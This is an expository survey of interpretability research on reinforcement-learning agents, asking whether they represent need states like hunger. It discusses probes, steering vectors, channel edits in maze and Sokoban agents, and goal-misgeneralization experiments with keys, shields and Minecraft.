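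The correlation, the narrow connection and the change in choices are good evidence for tracking and causal effect. The two numbers also persist through steps on which the agent meets nothing, and the hunger number follows true hunger down to zero after a meal. Three actions and four kinds of object leave little room for breadth. Transfer is untested, since the agent probably met every kind of object at most levels of hunger during training. Adding an object that appeared in training only when hunger was low, like the berries in the case of agent B, would help test it.

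An agent modelled on an electric fish shows a little more breadth, though its designers gave it the energy level. The fish, *Gnathonemus petersii*, senses its surroundings by emitting electric pulses. Johnson-Yu, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent active sensing behaviors in artificial electric fish agents*, trained an agent to forage in a simulated tank 60 centimetres square. The agent can detect food and walls within 14 centimetres, but only if it emitted a pulse on the previous step. Its energy falls with time, activity and each pulse. The reward includes penalties for starving and overeating.

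The trained agent kept its energy slightly below the maximum. When its energy was low, it swam fast and pulsed often, both of which help to end the shortage. When its energy was high, it swam slowly and left longer gaps between many of its pulses. The frequent pulses only make sense as a way to find food, since a rule for saving energy would have made a hungry agent pulse less. Energy was the best predictor of the pulse rate, ahead of the distance to food.

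It is less clear that the agent has a specific need for food. A general drive of the kind Hull proposed, which energises all behaviour, would also make it swim faster and pulse more often, and we can't distinguish the two in an agent with only one need. Its behaviour may also partly cause the changes in its energy level, because swimming and pulsing use up energy. An experimenter could settle the direction of causation by fixing the energy reading at different values and comparing what the agent did.

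Johnson-Yu and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most, to the agent's recurrent state. Low-energy and high-energy states separated along the second of these directions. The analysis does not use the energy level, so energy must be associated with a fairly large part of what changes in the network. But the network receives energy as an input at every step, and a slowly changing input could produce such a pattern even in an untrained recurrent network. The researchers describe their results as preliminary.

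### A rhythm that continues in constant light

Unlike these experiments, Labash, Stelzer and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Adaptive Circadian Rhythms in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, removed a cue from a trained agent to see whether an internal variable, in this case a daily rhythm, would continue without it. Their agent collects food in a 5-by-5 grid, where day and night last 20 steps each. It earns 1 point for each piece of food and loses 2.5 for each step away from home at night. It receives a signal showing whether it is day or night, but not how much of the day is left. The journey home from the feeding area takes at least four steps, so the agent has to leave before dark.

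After four normal days, the researchers fixed the signal at "day" or "night" for four more. The average activity of the agent's 128 recurrent units kept rising and falling about every 40 steps, and the agent still left the feeding area in a daily pattern. Before training, the same units did not oscillate in constant light. The rhythm first appeared after about 55 of the 37,500 training episodes.

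An agent could have solved the task more simply by counting the steps since sunrise and going home after a certain number. Labash and colleagues acknowledge that this would have worked equally well in training, but they rule it out because the count would need a new sunrise to restart it, and none came in constant light. The rhythm was less robust when the signal was fixed at "night", where it was present at some stages of training and absent at others.

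The researchers also lengthened one day or one night by ten steps, which had never happened in training. The agent left the food too early the next day but adjusted within three days. Two separately trained networks shifted their rhythms differently after a brief flash of light or darkness, so the details of a mechanism found in one network may not hold for another.

This is a good demonstration of persistence but not of a need, because the rhythm tracks the time of day and nothing the agent does ends the night, so there is no relief. Experimenters could still use the same method to look for a hunger variable, by fixing an agent's energy reading at 90 per cent while its true energy fell. An agent that relied entirely on the reading would keep behaving as if it were nearly full, while one that also kept its own estimate of its energy would eventually look for food.

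Other artificial foragers have an internal variable that changes much of their behaviour but does not track a shortage. In *Emergence of Memory-Driven Command Neurons in Evolved Artificial Agents*, Aharonov-Barki, Beker and Ruppin (2001) used simulated evolution to produce the networks that control such foragers, keeping and varying the best performers. In experiments with different sensory inputs, they repeatedly found a "command neuron" that switched the whole network between radically different modes of behaviour.

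Such a neuron influences behaviour as a need state should, because this one internal variable reorganises much of what the agent does. But in agents that could sense their position, it responded to their location and heading. If an experiment recorded only eating, a neuron that switches a forager from travelling to feeding when it reaches a feeding place could be mistaken for a hunger signal. To tell the two apart, an experimenter would have to keep the agent in one place and vary how much it had eaten.

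### Energy that a network carries and hardly uses

Hayes's 2026 preprint is unusual because it combines probes with interventions on agents that have an energy supply. The agents have 40 steps to eat three resources on a small grid while avoiding threats. Some have ordinary recurrent networks, and others have spiking networks, whose units communicate in brief pulses as neurons do. All of them receive their energy level and a hand-built record of recent cues that fades over time.

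Hayes first tried to predict from activations early in an episode whether the agent would eat everything safely and without too many failed attempts. The best AUC was 0.802, for a spiking network, compared with 0.498 when he shuffled the outcomes. The ordinary recurrent network reached 0.715. The activations contain information about how the episode will go, but so do the inputs. Averaged across networks, the AUC was 0.760 using internal activity, 0.757 using the observations alone and 0.841 using the hand-built record alone. The networks' own processing therefore added little that a probe could not get from the observations or the record.

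Probes for low energy did better, reaching 0.927 on the internal data after Hayes removed the explicit energy features, and 0.886 on a narrower set that covered only the core of the network. Probes on the agents' observations without the energy reading reached only 0.663, so the correlation between energy and the other cues does not fully explain the results from the internal data. With the energy reading included, probes on the observations reached 1.0.

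The interventions suggest the agents hardly needed the energy reading. When Hayes replaced it with a neutral value, the success rate fell by only 0.008 on average, and the reward rose slightly. When he switched off the sensor that tells the agent it is standing on food, the success rate fell by 0.373. The spiking networks also have a hand-built mechanism that adjusts their units according to energy, and disabling it reduced the success rate by 0.038.

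The task probably explains much of this. An agent has to eat three resources within 40 steps whether it is hungry or not, so the same behaviour is best at nearly every energy level. The measure of success would also not detect a change in behaviour that didn't affect the outcome, such as a hungry agent taking a more dangerous route and still succeeding. But the experiment shows that a probe for low energy can give excellent results on a network even when the energy reading makes almost no difference to the network's success.

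### A need or a value estimate

A probe that appears to detect hunger may actually be detecting the agent's value estimate, which is its prediction of future reward. In most survival tasks, a hungry agent can expect less reward than a full one because it may die soon. Any activation that predicts future reward will then fall as hunger rises, so a probe can use it to predict hunger. Sokoloski and colleagues' evidence from recurrent agents is particularly open to this explanation because they measured satiety through the value estimate. In the electric-fish agent, the recurrent part of the network feeds into both the part that chooses actions and the part that estimates value. Training therefore encourages the recurrent part to carry information about value, which may partly explain why its activations differ with energy level.

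It is less certain that a network trained only to choose actions contains a value estimate. Dumas, Laurito and colleagues looked for one in agents that played Pong against each other and had a policy network for choosing actions and a separate value network. One of the two kinds of probe they tried learned to predict the value network's output from the policy network's activations, with some success.

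The other kind of probe was trained without any values to learn from. It relied on one player's gain being the other's loss, so a position worth 0.6 to one player should be worth −0.6 to the opponent. The researchers showed the network each position from both sides and trained the probe to find a quantity that changed sign between the two views, with an extra training term to keep it from always outputting 0. The probe found something like value in the value network, but in the policy network it found which side the ball was on and which side it was approaching.

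Those quantities also change sign when the players swap places, so the probe met the researchers' criterion without finding value. The other probe's success is also harder to interpret, because it may have computed an approximate value from the ball's position and direction. Dumas and colleagues present the work as an early exploration and give no numerical scores. Their value network also modelled value poorly, rating most positions as about even until the ball had passed a player. A reader suggested making the paddle miss the ball by increasing distances to see whether the probe's output changed as expected reward should. The evidence that policy networks contain a value estimate is therefore weak, but the possibility is plausible enough that a study of hunger has to rule it out.

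A value estimate and a need respond differently to circumstances other than the shortage. Suppose that, in a world with a reward like that of the Doom foragers, value is 10 times the agent's energy, plus 4 if food is close and minus 7 if a predator is close.

| Situation | Energy | Shortage | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry, food close | 0.2 | 0.8 | 6 |
| Hungry, nothing close | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2 |
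| Full, nothing close | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 |
| Full, predator close | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2 |

During ordinary play, an agent's energy and value estimate may correlate so strongly that a probe trained to predict one also predicts the other well. An experimenter can distinguish them by choosing situations where only one should change. Placing food near a hungry agent should change its value estimate but not an activation that represents the shortage. That activation should differ greatly between a hungry agent with nothing nearby and a full agent threatened by a predator, even though their value estimates should be the same. With enough recorded frames, the experimenter can run a similar test by checking whether a probe still predicts energy among frames with nearly equal value estimates.

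The drive function makes hunger easier to separate from the value estimate. Suppose an agent is 40 units short, which is a drive of 1,600 in the earlier example. If it is about to reach enough food to fill it up, its expected reward is about 1,600. If no food is within reach and its drive stays at 1,600, its expected reward is 0, the same as for a full agent that stays full. Value therefore rises with hunger only when food is available. If a probe trained on such an agent detects hunger equally well with and without food nearby, it is probably not relying on the value estimate.

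Changing an overall value estimate should also have different effects from changing a hunger variable. The value estimate measures how good the situation is but not what would improve it. Lowering it might not change behaviour, as in a dueling network, or it might make the agent generally more cautious or more active. Raising a hunger variable should make the agent favour food in particular. The difference would be easiest to see in an agent that needs both food and water. A shortage of either lowers the overall value, but only raising a variable specific to food could make the agent visit food more often without also making it visit water more often.

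The distinction is less sharp when an estimate concerns a single need. In the modular agents of Dulberg and colleagues, each network predicts only the reward from restoring one level. When that level is far below its target, the network's estimate for moving towards the missing resource should be high, and adding it to the other networks' estimates makes the agent more likely to go that way. If such an estimate also changed several behaviours, and did so in new situations, it would meet the definition of a need state, even though the network had learned it as a prediction of reward.

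## Changing activations in maze-solving and planning agents

Raising a hunger variable should send an agent towards food, while lowering the agent's value estimate should not. Testing such predictions requires changing activations inside a running network. The most detailed experiments of this kind use agents that find cheese in mazes or push boxes in puzzles. These agents never run short of anything, so the experiments cannot uncover a need state. But they do test how well an intervention can distinguish a motive from information about the world, and a study of hunger would face the same problem.

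### Three kinds of intervention

The simplest intervention is to overwrite an activation with a number the experimenter chooses. Suppose a layer of a Seaquest network has the activations (3, 1, 0) when the oxygen tank is full, and the last one seems to rise as oxygen falls. The experimenter could set it to 5, run the rest of the network on (3, 1, 5), and see whether the submarine goes up.

Resampling takes the new value from another run of the same network. For example, if the activations on a frame with a nearly empty tank are (2, 4, 2), copying only the last one into the original run gives (3, 1, 2). Resampling can also test whether that activation carries any information besides the oxygen level. If it doesn't, copying it from any frame with the same oxygen level should leave the submarine's behaviour unchanged, however else the two frames differ.

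A steering vector is a difference between the activations in two situations, like the one suggested for Seaquest at the start. The experimenter usually adds some multiple of it to a whole layer on later frames:

h′ = h + α × (h₁ − h₂)

Here h is the layer's normal activations on the current frame, h₁ and h₂ are its activations in the two situations, and α sets the strength and direction of the change. With the numbers above, the vector for low oxygen is (2, 4, 2) − (3, 1, 0) = (−1, 3, 2). Adding it once to the activations (4, 0, 1) on a later frame gives (3, 3, 3). The vector contains every difference between the two situations, so ideally they should differ only in oxygen.

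### An agent with two destinations

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, used all three interventions on a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained. The network controls a mouse in a randomly generated maze, where reaching a piece of cheese earns the reward and ends the episode. The network has about 3.5 million weights and no memory, and its input is a small colour image of the entire maze. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5 by 5 block of squares in the top-right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it, sometimes heads for the top-right corner, and in certain mazes reaches neither.

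The researchers looked at about 5,000 mazes with a decision square, where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. Always guessing that the mouse would reach the cheese was right 71.4 per cent of the time. A logistic regression raised this to 82.4 per cent using the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner, and both the number of steps and the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. The mouse was less likely to reach the cheese as any of these distances grew. The distance between the cheese and the corner mattered most, since removing it lowered accuracy to 75.9 per cent, while removing either of the others lowered it only to just under 82 per cent.

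Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing cheese nearby activates the mouse's pursuit of it, even though straight-line distance shouldn't matter to a mouse that can't walk through walls. They are more confident about the effect of the number of steps, which is closely related to straight-line distance. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Mini and colleagues, 2023), a blog post that preceded the paper, describes two mazes that illustrate the influence of the corner. In one, the mouse takes a four-square detour to collect the cheese. In the other, the cheese is farther from the corner, and the mouse won't take a two-square detour. The strength of its pursuit therefore varies a good deal with the layout of the maze, but not with anything about the mouse's own condition.

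### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

One layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels. Each channel is a 16 by 16 grid of activations that corresponds roughly to the image of the maze, so the layer has 32,768 activations. The researchers looked at the channels when the cheese was in different places and found 11 whose positive activations moved with it.

The researchers tested these channels by replacing their activations with those from a second maze with different walls. This changed the mouse's most likely action at the decision square in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly through the location of the cheese, but they must also carry something else, because otherwise the second figure would be zero.

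As a control, the researchers also resampled 11 channels chosen at random from the rest. This time they measured the average change in action probabilities over every free square of 30 mazes.

| Resampled channels | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The cheese's location made a moderate difference for the cheese-tracking channels and little difference for the others. These results were somewhat weaker than Turner had expected, according to the earlier post, which suggests that the researchers had happened to select channels with an unusually large influence on behaviour. Channel 55, one of the 11, changed the probabilities by 0.18 per cent with the cheese in the same place and 0.31 per cent with it elsewhere, while channel 52, which the researchers picked at random, changed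 them by 0.06 per cent either way.

A large influence could magnify a small amount of other information in a channel, such as the position of nearby walls. It cannot be the full explanation, because a channel that carried only the cheese's location would have the same values in both mazes and change nothing. The averages are also low partly because they include many squares where the mouse has only one sensible move.

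The researchers then overwrote a single activation in channel 55, setting it to +5.5 at a position of their choice. The mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure how well this worked, they took the shortest path from the start to the chosen square and calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct moves:

score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)

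If the mouse makes the three correct moves on a path with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the score is 0.6, the cube root of their product (0.216). In 13 by 13 mazes with no cheese, the average score over all squares was 0.647 after editing channel 55 and 0.695 after editing all 11 channels with a smaller value for each.

These scores describe single steps. A mouse that made each correct move with probability 0.647 would complete a ten-step path without a mistake 1.3 per cent of the time, rising to 2.6 per cent with probability 0.695, though it could still arrive after a wrong turn. The unedited mouse also has fairly high scores for squares near its usual route to the top-right corner, so the averages are not entirely due to the edits. The edits raised the chance of reaching squares at every distance from that route, but distant squares remained the hardest to steer the mouse towards.

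### The cheese vector and the top-right vector

The researchers computed a "cheese vector" from two images of the same maze, one with the cheese and one without, with the mouse at its starting square. At that square, subtracting the vector is trivial, because it turns the activations with cheese into those without it:

h₁ − (h₁ − h₂) = h₂

But the researchers subtracted this same vector wherever the mouse was in the maze. The activations are different away from the start, and training had not prepared the network for having them changed in this way. Across 100 mazes, subtracting the vector greatly reduced the probability that the mouse would turn towards the cheese at the decision square, but adding it did not increase that probability.

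In many mazes, subtracting the cheese vector had the same effect on the mouse's behaviour as removing the cheese from the image, but in a few the effects differed. A cheese vector from one maze also worked in another, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of where it had been in the first maze.

They computed their "top-right vector" from a different pair of images, the original maze and a version with a path added to the extreme top-right corner. Adding this vector made the mouse more likely to go to the top right, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to go there. Turner, who supervised the project, reports in a separate post that a top-right vector from one maze often worked in another with different walls. Adding the top-right vector and subtracting the cheese vector at the same time produced both effects.

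Turner also tested the cheese vector on the other networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained, each with the cheese in a corner block of a different size. It worked in nearly all of them, with one ambiguous case. It failed in the network trained with the cheese always in the same corner square, which never went out of its way for cheese anyway. The method is not limited to one network, but Turner had earlier tried and failed to find other vectors for the maze agent, so cheese and the corner may be unusually easy cases.

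### Where something is and how strongly an agent pursues it

Mini and colleagues describe their interventions in terms of motivation. They refer to the network's "internal motivational API", a set of controls that an outsider can use to change what the agent pursues. They suggest that the network tracks the priority of going to the top-right corner, and that adding the top-right vector raises that priority.

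A reader of the earlier post objected that channel 55 may only encode where the cheese is. If someone tells you that the biscuits are in a different cupboard, you will go to that cupboard, but you won't be any hungrier. The reply was that "cheese-seeking motivation" is shorthand for the part of the network's computation that attracts the agent to a place that depends on the cheese. Changing where the cheese appears to be would then count as changing part of the motivation. This usage is legitimate, but it combines where the food is with how much the agent wants it, and a study of hunger has to keep these separate.

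A simple formula separates them. Suppose the pull of each square on the mouse is:

pull = desire for cheese × signal that the square contains cheese

If desire is 0.5 and the signal is 1 at the cheese and 0 everywhere else, the cheese has a pull of 0.5. Setting the signal to 1 at an empty square gives that square the same pull, so the mouse may go where there is no cheese. Doubling the desire instead raises the pull of the cheese to 1 and leaves every empty square at 0. Editing a location variable should therefore create or move a destination, while editing the strength of pursuit should change the pull of the cheese wherever it is.

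Channel 55 and the cheese vector mainly represent the cheese's location. Editing channel 55 sends the mouse to places with no cheese. Subtracting the cheese vector usually has the same effect as hiding the cheese, but it stops working if the cheese has moved more than about two squares. A vector that weakened the desire for cheese should work however far the cheese had moved. Adding the vector may do nothing because the network already detects the cheese at full strength.

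The top-right vector transfers between mazes, which makes it look more like a strength of pursuit. But it may only encode "there is an open path here". Such a vector would transfer just as well, because the corner of a full-sized maze is always in the same part of the image, and the two images that produced the vector differed in whether the corner had an open path. This would also explain why subtracting the vector has no effect, since an ordinary maze has no such path to remove.

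One of Turner's failed transfers supports the location reading. Small mazes fill only part of the image, with padding around them, so the top-right corner of a small maze can lie near the middle of a large one. When Turner took a vector from a small maze and added it in a larger one, the mouse went to the middle. If the vector had raised the priority of reaching the top right, the mouse should have gone to the large maze's own corner. (In another transfer the mouse tended to go up and then right without quite reaching the corner, so the vector may also encode directions of travel.)

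The mouse's detours would be a better test of how strongly it wants the cheese. An intervention that increased this desire should make the mouse accept longer detours to the cheese in many positions, without attracting it to empty squares. None of the vectors the researchers found has this effect.

Even a vector that passed this test would not represent a need. The mouse has no energy level or other deficit that could rise or fall, and the episode ends at the cheese, so eating cannot make it less interested in the next piece. The network also has no memory in which a need could persist. A foraging agent would be a better subject because its hunger depends on what it has eaten, not on where the food is. An experimenter could raise a suspected hunger variable when no food was in sight. If the agent began to search widely, that would suggest the variable represents hunger, whereas walking straight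 to one empty square would suggest it represents food at that location.

Neither the maze experiments nor the Sokoban experiments described next changed a representation of health, energy or inventory. Hayes's experiment is closer in subject because it replaced an energy reading with a neutral value, but that reading was an input to the network rather than a variable the network had computed.

### Plans in Sokoban

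Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Two groups studied Sokoban agents with the same kind of recurrent network. It has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one activation for every square of the board.

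In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) first trained linear probes on an agent's activations. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would step onto the square, and from which side. Each probe received only the 32 activations at that square. The probes did much better than similar ones trained on the raw board, so the activations contained information about the agent's future moves that a linear probe could not get from the board.

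The researchers then used the probes to steer the agent. A probe has a list of 32 weights for each answer, such as "right" or "never". Adding the weights for "never" to the activations at a square should make the network treat that square as one the agent will not use. The researchers made levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the weights for "never" along the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the interventions with random weights of about the same size.

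| Layer | Agent's route, probe weights | Agent's route, random weights | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe weights worked much better, and they redirected the agent for an entire level instead of a single move. But random weights also succeeded surprisingly often, and their results varied so widely that some sets must have worked most of the time. Random weights probably succeeded because these levels have only two routes, so almost any interference with the short route may send the agent along the long one. A study of hunger that offered an agent only food or no food would have the same weakness. Without a comparison to random vectors, an experimenter could mistake a general disturbance for an effect on appetite.

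Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected the channels directly in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* and classified 59 of the 96 as path channels, which hold the planned moves of the agent and the boxes. For example, a high activation at a square in a "box right" channel means the agent will push a box right from that square.

Some of these channels store moves far in advance. If two boxes will pass through the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the second box's direction until the first box has gone through, and then a short-term channel takes it over. Like a need, this activation persists while it should not affect the next move, but it represents a plan that the agent can complete rather than a shortage.

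Taufeeque and colleagues checked their classification by setting a channel's previous value to zero, then letting the network recompute its activation from the current board and the other channels. This erases the channel's long-term information while keeping activations close to what the network normally produces. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the rate of solved levels by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels reduced it by 41.3 per cent, so the number of channels erased does not fully explain the difference.

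They also edited the channels to change the agent's next action and compared the results with those of probe-based edits.

| What the experimenters edited | Share of edits that changed the action as intended |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels, pooled over the board | 99.7% |
| Next-action channels, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Box-movement probe | 82.5% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
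| Agent-movement probe | 20.7% |

Taufeeque and colleagues explain the probes' lower scores by the fact that the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan. The advantage of the channels was small for boxes and large for the agent. (The agent-movement channels matter only when the agent is not pushing a box, and the researchers did not exclude the moves when it was.)

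Edits to the next-action channels are the most successful, but they provide the least evidence about motives. They control the agent almost perfectly because these channels come just before its choice of move. Editing a similar "go up" channel in Seaquest would bring the submarine to the surface nearly every time, even if the network did not represent oxygen. A high success rate on one action therefore does not meet the test of breadth.

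Another of their findings complicates the search for hunger. The training reward subtracted 0.1 for every step, and the agent prefers short routes, but the activations for long routes are no weaker than those for short ones. Instead, the network extends possible paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, a few squares at a time. Shorter paths usually connect first, and competing directions then suppress each other until one remains. The researchers used this knowledge to make the agent take the longer of two paths.

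Taufeeque and colleagues compare the path channels to a value estimate, because targets produce positive activations and obstacles produce negative ones that can cancel an entire path. They also think the network's separate value output probably counts the squares in the plan. But the agent's preference for short routes seems to come from the timing of its computations rather than from a variable that measures length. Similarly, an agent low on energy could prefer nearby food because of how its plans compete, without having a single hunger variable that an experimenter could raise or lower.

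### How interventions can mislead

An edit can put a network into a state that no input would produce. Mini and colleagues chose +5.5 for channel 55 by trying different values on one maze. Turner found that adding the top-right vector at half strength had minor effects in that maze and at full strength had large ones, but at 20 times full strength the mouse tended to go down or left almost everywhere. Random numbers about as large as those in the cheese vector also made the mouse's movements somewhat incoherent. Turner finds it puzzling that these vectors work at all, since the network never encountered such activations in training.

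Resampling reduces the problem because every copied value comes from a real run, but some mismatch remains. The network receives the cheese channels of one maze together with the walls of another, and the cheese may even appear to be inside a wall. For a hunger variable, experimenters could use only values that occur during normal play and compare the edited agent with one that is actually short of food. If setting the variable to "nearly starving" makes the agent behave in ways that no starving agent does, the edit has probably disrupted something else.

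Ordinary activation values can also indicate something different in unfamiliar surroundings. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* examines another channel of a maze network, channel 121. In mazes like those used in training, a total activation above 30 meant that the way to the cheese was almost certainly up, but this did not hold in other mazes. A test of transfer has to use unfamiliar situations, so a value that meant "low energy" in training may no longer mean that when the experimenter inserts it.

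Redundant circuits cause the opposite mistake, which is concluding from an edit that a variable doesn't matter when it does. Editing 11 channels of the maze network steered the mouse only slightly better than editing one. Putting real cheese on a square attracted the mouse more than either edit did, so Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other cheese-tracking circuits they did not find. If an agent represented hunger in several places, changing one might have little effect because the others would still carry the true level. Redundancy could also explain why Jaunet and colleagues' Doom agent survived almost as long with half of its memory set to zero, since the other half may have held the same information.

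The comparison with real cheese is useful because experimenters can make a similar one for hunger. As well as editing a hunger variable, they can make the agent hungry by withholding food. If withholding food changes behaviour much more than the edit does, the edit probably misses part of the mechanism.

Finally, a vector can produce the expected behaviour for an unrelated reason. If the submarine in Seaquest usually has a diver on board by the time its oxygen is low, a low-oxygen vector made from average activations will also contain the difference between having a diver and not having one. Adding the vector might then make the submarine surface because the network treats the dive as complete. The cheese vector largely avoids this problem because it comes from two images that differ only in the cheese. An experimenter could do the same for Seaquest by drawing one frame twice with oxygen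 bars of different lengths.

Even matched frames differ in everything the network computes from the oxygen bar, including its value estimate. *Exploring shard like behavior* reports that, in a cheese-seeking agent, the distance to the cheese had its clearest influence in the late layers, particularly the one just before the value output. A vector from a late layer may therefore be more likely to include a change in value. To check for this, the experimenter could make a second vector from frames with a full tank, with and without sharks closing in, and scale it to lower the value estimate as much as the oxygen vector does. If the second vector sent the submarine to the surface just as often, the submarine would be responding to danger in general and not to a shortage of air.

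## Behaviour when a resource stops being useful

Experimenters can also change an agent's circumstances after training, without altering its activations directly. When the agent is short of keys, a need for them and a fixed habit of collecting them predict much the same behaviour, because either would lead it to go for the next key. Once it has enough, it should pursue keys less if a need was driving it, but keep collecting them if it was acting from habit.

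### Surplus keys

Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, created a surplus of keys in a maze game with keys and chests. The agent picks up any key it touches. If it touches a chest while carrying a key, it opens the chest, uses up one key and receives a reward. Keys earn no reward by themselves. The training mazes contained twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes contained twice as many keys as chests.

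In the test, the agent routinely made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its inventory display, in the top right corner of the screen, while chests remained closed. Koch and colleagues say the agent learned to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They give no frequencies for either behaviour.

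An agent that makes detours for keys and gives up reward to get them looks strongly driven. But a need state tends to remove a deficit, and this agent kept collecting when there was no deficit left. The deficit can be written as:

shortage = closed chests − keys in the inventory

In a training maze with 10 chests and 5 keys, the shortage of keys (unopened chests minus keys held) starts at 10. Each key the agent collects lowers it by 1, and opening a chest leaves it unchanged because that uses up one key and removes one unopened chest. The shortage therefore never falls below 5, even after the agent has found every key. In a test maze with 5 chests and 10 keys, the shortage starts at 5 and reaches 0 after the agent collects five keys. An agent with a need for keys should lose interest in them at that point, but this agent did not.

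The example also shows a weakness in the experiment. The agent never had enough keys during training, so it could not learn what to do when the shortage reached 0. Its network might track the shortage correctly between 5 and 10 but not below 5. That would still be a failure of transfer and relief, but it would not mean that the network had no record of the shortage. In training, though, the best response to every level of shortage was to fetch another key if one was left, so the agent gained little by letting the level affect its behaviour.

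Stockpiling can be consistent with a need, since animals also eat in anticipation of a future shortage. Here the surplus keys had no future use, and Koch and colleagues point out that collecting them only delayed the reward. But with their discount factor of 0.999, a detour of 20 steps reduces the discounted value of the last chest by only about 2 per cent.

In some episodes, the agent chased the keys shown in its inventory display. The network had no recurrent state and saw one frame at a time, so the display was its only direct record of how many keys it held. An agent with a need for keys should be able to stop when the display is full, but in these episodes the network apparently treated keys it already had as keys it still had to get.

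Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, 2025) rebuilt the game to find out how much experience of surplus keys an agent needs. Most of their training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, and they varied the proportion that had 10 keys and 3 chests. With ordinary training, agents did badly in the surplus mazes until those mazes made up around 10 per cent of the training set.

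Training may never correct over-collecting when surplus mazes are rare, largely because the habit then barely lowers the average score. Suppose over-collecting lowers an agent's score by 0.2 points in each surplus maze. If one training maze in 100 has a surplus, the average falls by only 0.002. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried methods that concentrate training on mazes where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. When they supplied the exact best scores, their most flexible method worked even with one surplus maze in 100,000. But it did worse than ordinary training on keys and chests when it had to estimate the best scores from the agent's past results.

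Training an agent on mazes with surplus keys makes it harder to test for need states. The agent may simply have learned another rule for mazes of that kind, so if it leaves the extra keys alone there, this no longer shows that its behaviour transfers to unfamiliar situations.

### Shields without monsters

In the keys game, the agent acquires more of a resource than it can use. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a game in which the reason for having a resource disappears. The agent moves on a 14-by-14 grid that starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples. It gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 point each time it runs into a monster without a shield. If it has a shield, the collision destroys both the monster and the shield. The agent sees the whole grid and the number of shields it holds, up to a maximum of 10.

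The researchers trained some agents on episodes of 25 steps and others on episodes of 100 or 200 steps, then tested all of them for 200 steps. Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, but trained agents often destroy all of them later. The agents trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Those trained on 100 or 200 steps behaved almost identically, and once the monsters were gone they picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random.

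The short-episode agents adjusted somewhat. Shah and colleagues place the agents' behaviour between always preferring shields and preferring them only while monsters are present. This could reflect a need for protection that carried over imperfectly to a world without monsters. But the results are averages over eight separately trained agents, so they could also arise if a few agents adjusted fully and the others did not adjust at all.

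The agents trained on longer episodes behaved as an agent with a need for protection would, but they had met empty grids in training. They might have learned to look for shields whenever a monster is visible, regardless of how many they hold, whereas a need would depend on both monsters and shields. The invented predictions below distinguish this rule from a need and from a habit.

| Situation | Habit of collecting | Rule triggered by monsters | Need for protection |
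|---|---|---|---|
| 5 monsters, no shields | collects | collects | collects |
| 5 monsters, 8 shields | collects | collects | stops |
| No monsters, no shields | collects | stops | stops |

Agents trained on short episodes mostly experienced situations like those in the first two rows. The comparison between training lengths concerns the last row, where behaviour can't show whether an agent follows a rule or has a need. An experimenter could test this by comparing agents that face the same monsters with different numbers of shields, but Shah and colleagues report behaviour by time step. This comparison would be easy to make in the game because the number of shields is an input that an experimenter can set.

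### An agent with a six-second memory

VPT (Video PreTraining) is an agent that plays Minecraft, a game of gathering materials and making tools. It learned first from 70,000 hours of human play, then through reinforcement learning to make a diamond pickaxe. It succeeds in about 2 per cent of episodes, and a successful attempt takes 3 to 10 minutes. In *Interpretability in Action*, Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) examined how VPT stays on such a long task when its memory covers only 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds.

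VPT can get much of the information it needs from the screen. If the row of carried items shows a stone pickaxe but no iron one, the agent should probably be looking for iron ore. VPT also copes when items are in a part of the inventory that is visible only when the menu is open. Jucys and colleagues infer that it probably uses its memory of past frames, and they found that it kept attending to a few of them, such as the one showing a message that it had made a stone pickaxe. When they reset its memory at every step, VPT struggled to chop a single log and never made anything.

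A shortage of wood can last for minutes, but VPT can keep a record of it for only a few seconds unless something renews that record. The game stores the amount of wood, so VPT can renew the record by looking at the carried items or opening the menu. Some information lasts longer without being renewed. After Jucys and colleagues inserted one image of the inventory, its effect on the action probabilities lasted more than 128 frames, but was only around 0.1 per cent.

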